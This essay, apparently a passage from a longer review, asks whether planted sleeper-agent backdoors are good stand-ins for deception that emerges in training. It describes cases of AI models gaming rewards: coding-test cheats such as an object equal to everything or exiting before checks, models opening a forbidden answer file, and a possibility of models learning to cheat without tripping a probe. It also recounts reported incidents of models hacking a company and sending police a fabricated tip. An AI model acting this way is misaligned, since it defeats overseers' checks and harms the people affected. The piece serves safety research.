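A model that became deceptive in training has no clean twin to compare it with. The closest substitute is a copy that its developer saved earlier in training. But that copy also lacks everything else the model has learned since, so most of the differences between the two would be unrelated to deception. If the deception developed gradually, there might also be no clear point at which the model was still clean.

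Haselhorst and colleagues make their own twin by training a public model to imitate the suspect model on ordinary prompts. This works if the public model does not already have the hidden behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for a backdoor that one attacker planted, but less safe for deception that arises from common training methods, because other developers' models could have acquired it too. The two models might then agree on the prompts where a difference would reveal the deception.

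*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) uses planted traits to study a related problem. When a model learns from another model's answers, it can also inherit unwanted traits. In earlier experiments by Conmy, models inherited negative emotion, political censorship and a willingness to blackmail this way. Filtering out the answers that obviously displayed the trait did not always prevent the transfer.

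Rosser and colleagues study this under controlled conditions, using a poisoned set of answers together with a clean one. They report that their method can identify the planted trait without labelled examples of it. They can check the result because they know which trait is in the data, but a developer who suspected an inherited trait in a new model would have no known answer to check against.

Auditing games make the investigators' position more realistic. One team trains a model with a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. Haselhorst and colleagues cite Marks and colleagues (2025) for the general aim of finding hidden behaviour that the auditor was not told to look for. They describe such audits as feasible but labour-intensive. Another group has built "Taboo" models, which conceal a secret, so that researchers can practise extracting it.

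These games test whether investigators can find something unfamiliar, which a benchmark with a known behaviour does not. But the players know there is something to find and will keep looking until they find it, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model doesn't know whether to stop.

Even with planted backdoors, finding the hidden behaviour is harder than noticing that something is wrong. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tests a range of methods on a benchmark and reports that some could flag poisoned models but none could reliably reveal the backdoor. A flag without an explanation would be even less useful for deception that arises in training. The developer would have no clean version of the model to check it against, and would have to decide whether to hold back the model because of an unexplained anomaly.

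### Misbehaviour that nobody planted

Researchers can also look at models that misbehave although nobody trained them to. Several cases lie between a planted backdoor and fully natural deception.

In emergent misalignment, researchers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, and the model starts behaving badly in many other ways. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues) notes that experts surveyed before the discovery was published found this highly unexpected. The researchers choose the narrow behaviour, but the broader misbehaviour is a side effect. The model from before fine-tuning can serve as a clean counterpart. However, the misbehaviour is broad and needs no trigger, so ordinary testing has a good chance of finding it.

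Haselhorst and colleagues tested their detector on another mixed case, a model that cheats on coding tasks. Its makers first planted knowledge of how to cheat by training it on invented documents. These described tricks such as creating an object that counts as equal to everything, so that any check of the answer succeeds, or ending the program before the checks could fail. The model then learned to use such tricks through reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for doing so.

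The AI company Goodfire got models to cheat without planting either the behavior or the knowledge of how to do it. According to Booth, Goodfire gave models mathematical puzzles along with a file containing the answers, and told them not to open it. Training rewarded correct solutions, and the models learned to look in the file almost every time. Goodfire then used a probe that detects cheating to change what training rewarded, and says this sharply reduced the cheating.

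This experiment keeps much of what makes a benchmark useful, because the researchers know when cheating is possible, can count how often it happens and can compare the model with an earlier version. But the results come from the company that developed the technique, and the models were about 1/300th the size of the largest systems. Opening a forbidden file is also easy to observe, so the models were disobedient but not necessarily deceptive. A model that loses reward whenever a probe detects cheating might learn to cheat without setting off the probe, so the developer would need another way of checking it.

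More serious incidents have happened outside such experiments. Booth reports that in 2026 AI models hacked a multibillion-dollar company, interfered with government data and sent the police a fabricated tip about a homicide, and that their developers did not notice at the time.

He describes these incidents as cheating, because the models misbehaved to get the highest possible scores on tests. A sleeper agent, by contrast, passes its tests and misbehaves after its release.

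The table compares these cases with a planted sleeper agent and with the deception that researchers fear:

| Case | Did anyone train the behaviour directly? | What sets it off | Does it stay hidden in testing? | Clean counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeper agent | yes | a year or marker | yes | can be trained |
| emergent misalignment | only a narrow part of it | no special cue | no | the original model |
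| Goodfire's models | no, but the reward favoured it | an available answer file | no | the model before training |
| incidents of 2026 | no | a test to score well on | no, but developers missed it at first | none known |
| deceptive alignment | no | the model's own judgement | yes | at best, an earlier copy |

The unplanted cases show that training can produce serious misbehaviour that nobody asked for, but not that it produces models that wait for release before misbehaving. Among existing cases, only the planted sleeper agents reproduce that pattern, which is a good reason to keep using them.

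The unplanted cases can test whether a method developed on backdoors works on anything else, and the few results are mixed. The detector of Haselhorst and colleagues gave some signal on political censorship in a Qwen model, which they had not planted. Its ranking of prompts scored 0.54 with one way of measuring the difference in activations but only 0.30 with another, while random rankings averaged 0.16. Only two of the 518 groups of prompts were relevant to the censorship, so moving one group up or down could change the score a lot.

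Simple probes did worse in a study of models that had learned from human feedback to mislead people, although nobody intended this. The researchers reported that the probes did not generalise to this deception. This is the most direct challenge so far to the idea that success on sleeper agents carries over to deception that arises in training. But the result concerns one kind of probe, and a model that learns to sound convincing to human judges may have no plan to deceive, so other methods or other kinds of deception could give different results.

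A detector that fails on planted backdoors won't necessarily fail on deception that arises in training, either. It might miss a backdoor trained specifically to evade it, yet catch deception in a model that never had that training. A failure on a crude backdoor is more worrying, because features such as a fixed trigger and the traces of narrow fine-tuning make the backdoor easier to detect.

As a next step, Anthropic proposes finding training environments in which deception might develop naturally, and safely creating deceptive models this way in the laboratory. The TrojAI team tried something similar with small game-playing agents and did not succeed. If someone does succeed with a language model, running the existing probes on it before adjusting them would show much better than another planted backdoor whether planted backdoors can stand in for deception that arises in training.
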